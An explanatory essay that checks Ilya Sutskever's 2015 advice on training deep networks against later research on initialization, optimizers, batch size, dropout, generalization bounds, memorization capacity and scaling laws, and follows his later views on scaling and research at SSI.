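Sutskever recommends 0.02 to the "lazy". For very deep or unusual networks he suggests s/√width, with s "set to 0.1 or 1, or something like that". But in the example above, s = 1 preserves the signal, while s = 0.1 reduces it to 10⁻²⁰ of its original size, far worse than 0.02 does. Even s = 1 is too small for units that turn negative sums into zero. These halve the signal's mean square at each layer, leaving only about a thousandth of its size after 20 layers. In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues corrected for this with a standard deviation of √(2/width), in the same paper that reported beating the human score on ImageNet.

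Both of Sutskever's recipes for initial weights are still in use. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the open language model OLMo 2, reports switching from a scaled initialization to 0.02 for all weights, one of several changes made to stop sudden jumps in the error. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) also uses 0.02 throughout, while *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) scales the weights by layer width. The two recipes match only at a width of 2,500, where 1/√width equals 0.02, and OLMo 2 has widths of 4,096 and 5,120. The mismatch is manageable largely because OLMo 2's layers rescale their signals.

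### Learning rate

Sutskever tells readers to worry most about the learning rate. He gives 0.1 as a typical value. He also passes on a check that Krizhevsky used, which is to divide the size of each update by the size of the weights and aim for about 0.001. At that ratio, a thousand updates in the same direction would change the weights by their own size.

The value 0.1 suits plain SGD. Most large language models use adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's slope (m) and squared slope (v) and applies the update

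w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v cancels the scale of the slopes, so η roughly sets how far a weight can move in one step, and it must be much smaller than 0.1. OLMo 2 used peak rates of 0.0003 to 0.0009, and the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used 0.0002 and 0.00027.

Krizhevsky's ratio has held up better. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training with Muon, an optimizer that directly controls the size of each update. A typical update entry is 0.18 times the learning rate of 0.00026, or about 0.00005. For weights of typical size 0.02, the ratio would be about 0.002, close to the old rule.

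Learning-rate schedules have become more rigid. Sutskever suggests dividing the rate by 2 or 5 whenever progress on held-out data stops. The DeepSeek team raised the rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, held it constant for 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then lowered it to a tenth of that value over the next 12 trillion. Sutskever doesn't mention the gradual increase at the start, which is called warmup.

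### Batch size

Sutskever thought batches of one example would probably give the best results but wasted too much computing power, so he advised using the smallest batch that runs efficiently. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) reached almost the same conclusion in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*. They tested batches of 1 to 4,096 text sequences on a small transformer, and all four optimizers did best with the smallest batches, where even plain SGD was competitive. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD with a batch size of one matched a standard Adam set-up with a batch size of 512, although they had not tuned Adam at that scale.

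The most efficient batch size depends on the hardware. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used batches of 100.6 million tokens, since a large cluster has to keep many processors busy at once. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) supports Sutskever's warning about very large batches, but not his preference for the smallest. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained repeatedly on the same billion tokens of text, reached an error of 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences, compared with 3.037 at 256 and 3.001 at 32.

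Sutskever also claimed that once the gradient is averaged over the batch, doubling the batch doesn't require changing the learning rate, or "not too much, anyway." But in 2017, Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook trained image networks successfully by doubling the rate with every doubling of the batch, starting from 0.1 at 256 images. They reasoned that a larger batch means fewer steps, so each step has to go further. For Adam, a common rule multiplies the rate by √2 per doubling. This predicts a 32-fold increase from a batch of 1 to a batch of 1,024, but Marek and colleagues found that about threefold worked best. That is only 12% per doubling, which fits Sutskever's claim well. The repeated-data experiments gave mixed results. The best rate for two smaller models was the same at 64 and 512 sequences, while for the largest it rose fourfold between 32 and 256. Keeping the rate almost unchanged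 is therefore reasonable when the batch doubles once, but risky when it doubles ten times.

### Gradient clipping

A recurrent network multiplies its signals by the same weights at every step. A factor of 1.1 per step becomes almost 14,000 after 100 steps, and the gradient can explode in the same way. Sutskever's remedy is to measure the gradient's norm ‖g‖, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, and to shrink the gradient if the norm exceeds a limit c:

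g ← g · c / ‖g‖

Clipping shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. Sutskever limited the gradient's norm to 15 or 5, and warned that without clipping one may need a learning rate as small as 0.000001.

Gradient clipping is still used, though on newer kinds of network than those he recommended it for. OLMo 2, its successor in *Olmo 3* (2025) and the models in both 2026 papers on initialization all use a limit of 1.0. Limits for different networks aren't directly comparable, because the norm depends on the network and on how one measures the error. In a stress test, *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* set the limit at twice the median norm, which gave limits of 0.17 to 0.28. The usual limit of 1.0 was therefore about 7 to 12 times the median norm in those runs, and would clip only rare spikes.

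### Dropout and ensembles

Sutskever wrote of dropout, "There's little reason to not do it," but it can make language models worse. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights with and without dropout. Those trained without it predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. A model that sees each text only once has little chance to overfit, so dropout only hinders its training. Liu and colleagues still used dropout when they later trained the models repeatedly on small datasets, and *No Train No Gain* (2023) likewise notes that dropout helps when training data repeat.

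Sutskever explains ensembling with the odd example of two classifiers that have "an error rate of 70%", and says that when they agree, they are right. With 1,000 categories, this is nearly true. If their errors are independent and evenly spread, the two agree on the right answer 9% of the time and on the same wrong answer only 0.05% of the time. The claim is false for a yes-or-no question, because two wrong classifiers always agree. On such a question, a majority vote of three independent classifiers raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4% if each is right 70% of the time, but lowers it from 30% to 21.6% if each is wrong 70% of the time. Real networks trained on the same data share many errors, so they gain less from averaging than independent ones would.

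The advice to use ensembles has found a new use as developers begin to run short of fresh text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens and asked what unlimited computing power could achieve. They estimated that a single network, however large, could not get its error below 3.43. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million weights each did better. Ensembles take a lot of computing power to run, but Kim and colleagues trained one small network to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the improvement. The OLMo 2 team used a related method that needs less computing power. They repeated the last phase of training three or four times with the data in different orders, then averaged the weights instead of the predictions, so they had only one network to run.

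### What the list leaves out

The strangest omission is momentum, since Sutskever had published a paper in 2013, with Martens, George Dahl and Hinton, on the importance of initialization and momentum. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, which damps the zigzags that occur when the error is much steeper in some directions than in others. Marek and colleagues' results partly justify leaving it out, because they found momentum unnecessary with small batches, where the steps are too short to overshoot. The list also omits adaptive optimizers. Adam had appeared only weeks before the essay, but several older ones were available. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, is missing too. Kim and colleagues needed about 30 times the usual amount of it to prevent overfitting in their largest models when data was limited.

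Two other omissions were unavoidable, because the techniques became widely known only later in 2015. Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network, as rule 2 does for its inputs. Google researchers introduced the first popular version, batch normalization, in February. In December, Kaiming He and colleagues used residual connections to train their 152-layer network. A block with a residual connection adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. OLMo 2 combines the two techniques:

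output = x + normalize(F(x))

Here F is the computation inside the block. The signal x passes through unchanged, so it no longer shrinks or grows by a fixed factor at every layer, and normalization controls the size of what each block adds.

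## How much data a network needs, and how the essay relates to scaling

SGD lowers only the training error. Sutskever argues that the test error, which is the error on new examples, will also be low, using a theorem he credits to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable*. If training picks one function from a finite set of K, every function's training error will be close to its test error once the number of training examples exceeds log K "by a small constant factor". Sutskever skips the proof because it is easy, but the theorem's usefulness depends on how small that factor is.

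### Counting the bits in the weights

A network with N 32-bit weights takes up 32N bits, so there are at most 2³²ᴺ different networks. The bound on how much data the network needs depends on this count.

1. Choose one network before looking at the data. Its errors on m independent examples behave like m tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²).
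2. Training chooses the network after looking at the data, so the guarantee has to cover all K networks at once. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most K times as large, or 2K · e^(−2mε²).
3. Set K = 2³²ᴺ and require this chance to be tiny. When N is in the millions, the gap between training and test error is then at most about

√(32N · ln 2 / 2m)

Sutskever concludes that a network "won't overfit much" once it has more than 32N training examples. But at m = 32N, N cancels and the formula only limits the gap between training and test error to √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59. A network with no training errors could still get up to 59% of new examples wrong, which is worse than guessing at random on a yes-or-no question. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 takes 139 times as many examples, or about 4,400 per weight. Sutskever also suggests that perhaps only 4 bits of each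 weight matter and the rest are noise, in which case a small multiple of 4N examples would be enough. At m = 4N, the formula again gives 0.59.

AlexNet had 60 million weights, so the rule required 1.92 billion training examples. It had 1.2 million, or one for every 1,600 required. With that many examples, the formula gives a maximum gap of 23.5 between training and test error, which is no limit because error rates can't differ by more than 1. Even at 4 bits per weight, AlexNet had only 1/200 of the images it needed. Cropping and mirroring multiplied the images by 2,048, to about 2.5 billion, but the theorem requires independent examples, and crops of the same image are nearly identical.

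AlexNet could work anyway because the bound is a guarantee for the worst case. It covers every network the weights could represent, including networks that memorize the training set, whether or not SGD would find them. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted the labels almost perfectly even though the labels were unrelated to the images. With the correct labels, the same kinds of network did well on new photographs. No bound that depends only on the set of possible networks can account for both results, so the explanation must involve the data and the way SGD searches.

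### Double descent

Sutskever later helped revise the rule. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), which he wrote with Preetum Nakkiran and four others, describes how test error first falls as a network grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which the network can just fit all its training examples, and then falls again. The peak is clearest when some of the labels are wrong. At that size, the network has hardly any freedom left once it fits the wrong labels, so fitting them distorts its predictions on other inputs. A much larger network can fit them in many ways, and SGD tends to find one that distorts those predictions less. Near the peak, adding examples can even make a network worse, because it moves the peak to a larger size.

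In 2020 Sutskever told Fridman that the theory behind parameter counting was "very incomplete", since networks don't overfit even with less data than parameters. He added that with more data than parameters, one definitely won't overfit. This second claim is too strong, because test error in simple linear models peaks when the number of examples equals the number of weights, so having slightly more examples than weights is close to the worst case.

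Language models now satisfy the rule that AlexNet broke. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per weight. The formula would guarantee a gap below 0.08 if every token were an independent example, but neighbouring words are far from independent.

### Bits stored and examples needed

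Morris and colleagues also measured how much a network can store by training small transformers on strings of random tokens. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them, and the experimenters know exactly how many bits each string contains. As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

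This is close to Sutskever's guess of 4, and it supports his view that most of the 32 bits are noise. But it doesn't confirm his rule, because storage capacity differs from data requirement. Capacity is the most a network can memorize when the data have no patterns to learn. The data requirement is the number of examples a network needs before it does well on new ones, and it depends on how much structure the task has. The rule also matches each example with one bit, but a label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits. AlexNet's labels total 12 million bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the network could have stored them 18 times over, yet it learned to recognize new images.

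A measured capacity also gives only a lower limit on the number to put into the theorem. A network that can store 3.6N bits must have at least 2^(3.6N) distinguishable states, but it may have many more that training on random strings never reaches.

Capacity helps predict where double descent occurs. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, it began when the dataset contained more information than the model had capacity to store. On ordinary text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly relied on general patterns.

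*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found a much lower capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight, using two-layer transformers that had to memorize one random label per input rather than a whole string. Song and Ye then trained the same kind of model on division in arithmetic where numbers wrap around at a prime. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorize the training set but learned the general rule straight away. Song and Ye attribute this to the speed of memorization. By their fitted formula, memorizing a dataset that filled half a model's capacity took about 3,100 passes through the data, compared with 37 for one that filled a tenth. A small model may therefore find the rule before it finishes memorizing, while a larger one memorizes first.

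### What the scaling view added

Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, describes the hypothesis as the belief that intelligence is "just" simple units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at enormous scale. Sutskever shares the faith in size, data and simple training, but his essay differs on almost all the specifics.

| Question | Sutskever in January 2015 | Scaling view from 2020 |
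|---|---|---|
| How large should the network be? | Large enough to contain a solution | As large as the computing budget justifies |
| What data does it need? | Labelled examples of the task | Mostly unlabelled text on every subject |
| What does it learn first? | The task itself | To predict the next token |
| How much does depth matter? | It is the source of the network's power | Little compared with total size, within a wide range |
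| What does more scale bring? | A solution, or nearly one | A predictable fall in error |

Sutskever gives no formula for how much doubling the network or the dataset improves results. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured the effect of more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. Test error fell roughly as m^(−b), where m is the number of examples and b was between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at b = 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at b = 0.07. The gap between training and test error in Sutskever's theorem shrinks faster, as m^(−0.5), so four times the data halves it.

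In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted similar laws for language models. With ample data, error fell as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, so doubling N reduced error by about 5%. They also found that a model eight times as large needed only about five times as much data to avoid overfitting, less than the eight times implied by parameter counting.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind combined the two factors in 2022. For N weights and D training tokens, they estimated the error as

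L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that no amount of scale removes, since nobody can predict every word of a text. The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between weights and data. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for a predicted error of 1.99. Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, used about the same computing power for a predicted error of 1.94, and it did better on most tests. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that weights and data should grow together, at around 20 tokens per weight. This ratio is close to Sutskever's 32 examples per weight, but it is meant to use computing power efficiently rather than to prevent overfitting.

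### Learning without labels

Sutskever wrote that learning is "completely impossible" without a large set of input-output examples with fairly clean labels. Pre-training on text removed the need to label examples separately, because the next word of any text serves as the correct answer. In that sense it is still supervised learning, and the essay's methods carried over with little change. The essay lists language modelling among the successes of deep networks, but Sutskever did not foresee in it that a network trained to predict text would also learn so many other tasks.

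He came closer in August 2015, when he told Beyer that he couldn't even articulate what he wanted from unsupervised learning, but was convinced that the explanation was "right under our noses". He described success as a system that would passively watch many YouTube videos and then learn to recognize objects more accurately than it otherwise could have. In 2018 he and three OpenAI colleagues did the equivalent with text in the first GPT model, which learned to predict words in thousands of books before a short period of training on labelled tasks. GPT-3 often didn't need the labelled training. Gwern notes that it picked up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, after learning only to predict text.

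In August 2023 Sutskever offered an explanation in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He began with the theorem from the 2015 essay, which tells us why supervised learning works, and said that unsupervised learning had lacked anything similar. Why should getting better at predicting text help with a different task? His answer was compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a shorter file. Now let X be a large unlabelled dataset, Y the data for the task, and C the length of a file after compression. A good compressor exploits whatever X and Y have in common, so the amount it saves by compressing them together,

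C(X) + C(Y) − C(X and Y),

measures how much X can teach about Y. If X is a library and Y a set of exam questions, facts from the library make the answers cheaper to encode.

This makes the question precise, but the guarantee applies to an ideal compressor that no computer can run. Sutskever treated large networks trained by SGD as an approximation to it. How well they approximate it is still an empirical question, as the success of SGD was in 2015.

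### More computation

Sutskever forecast that models doing "even more computation" would do well, and he named the Neural Turing Machine, a network that learns to read from and write to an external memory, as an important step. That design never became common, but attention, its method of deciding where to read, did. Sutskever explained attention to Beyer with the example of a 100-word sentence. The network issues a query, compares it with every word, and averages the words, weighted by their similarity to the query. He thought this required too much computation for a 10,000-word document. Transformers compare every word with every other, which takes 100 million comparisons for such a document, and faster hardware has made that practical.

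The success of transformers only partly supports the forecast. Sutskever told Beyer that he meant more *sequential* computation, and transformers do less of it than recurrent networks when reading text. A recurrent network takes 1,000 sequential steps to read 1,000 words, while a transformer with 50 layers takes 50. Transformers succeeded largely because they process words in parallel, which made them faster to train and therefore easier to scale.

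Reasoning models fit the forecast much better. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, takes more steps by writing out intermediate results before it answers, and its accuracy rose with the time it spent on them. In a joint press release, NVIDIA (2026) and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, credit him with leading the research behind o1.

### Who thought of scaling first

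In December 2024, the NeurIPS conference gave Sutskever and his two co-authors an award for their 2014 paper on translation. In his acceptance talk, he showed a slide from their original presentation, given a month before he finished the essay. According to the slide, if you have a large dataset and train a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". Sutskever called this arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis. The essay makes the same argument at greater length and with more caution.

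Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, also praises Sutskever, arguing that he "saw the truth of deep learning better in 2015" than many people did a decade later. Lambert particularly admires Sutskever for calling the move from images to sequences a technicality, and infers that the later dominance of transformers wouldn't have surprised him, though he admits this is a stretch. Lambert's evidence is the *Talking Machines* interview, in which Sutskever discusses supervised learning and doesn't estimate what more scale would bring.

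Gwern also traces the idea further back, to early neural-network researchers and to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who decades ago extrapolated the falling price of computing. Moravec expected machines at the level of insects in the 2010s and the first ones approaching human ability in the 2020s. Gwern also cites a 2001 study in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several simple methods to choose between easily confused words. As the training text grew to a billion words, accuracy kept rising and the ranking of the methods changed, though the study did not use large neural networks. Sutskever's distinctive contribution was to combine the belief in scale with a reason to expect that deep networks in particular would benefit from it.

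### From scaling back to research

In the same talk, at the end of 2024, Sutskever said that pre-training as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He expanded on this in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2025), *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling, he said, because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But the data are finite, and he didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

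His main complaint was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. The theorem in the 2015 essay covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so a model can handle those perfectly and still fail at a different kind of task. Sutskever had made a similar complaint in 2015, when he told Beyer that the "huge open problem" was how to do more with less data.

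Headlines about the end of scaling overstated Sutskever's position. He soon clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. In July 2026 he announced a deal with NVIDIA to increase SSI's computing power tenfold, saying the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". He thus treats research and scaling as stages of the same plan. Outsiders can't yet judge the research, since SSI had released no notable models or papers when SiliconANGLE published *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported unconfirmed claims that the company's first model could update its own weights while reading a document.

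Other companies' models improved a great deal in 2026, especially in mathematics and programming. Sutskever had told Patel that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", and it has not petered out yet. This is compatible with his clarification, but it doesn't settle his central claim, because a high score doesn't show how many examples a model needed to reach it. The progress also doesn't prove that scale alone is enough, since developers changed their training methods while adding computing power.

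### The brain as proof

Sutskever still argues from the brain, as he did in 2015. He told Patel that people's ability to learn quickly and robustly proves that a machine could do it too, and he repeated his earlier caveat about how much a human neuron computes. He described superintelligence as resembling a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he says SSI's research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

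Sutskever has since extended his 2015 reasoning beyond split-second tasks. In a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, he predicted that AI will one day "do all the things that we can do" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*). His reason was that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital one should be able to do the same. Without the time limit, the argument supports the possibility of such a machine but gives no estimate of its size or design. In November 2025, he forecast that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.
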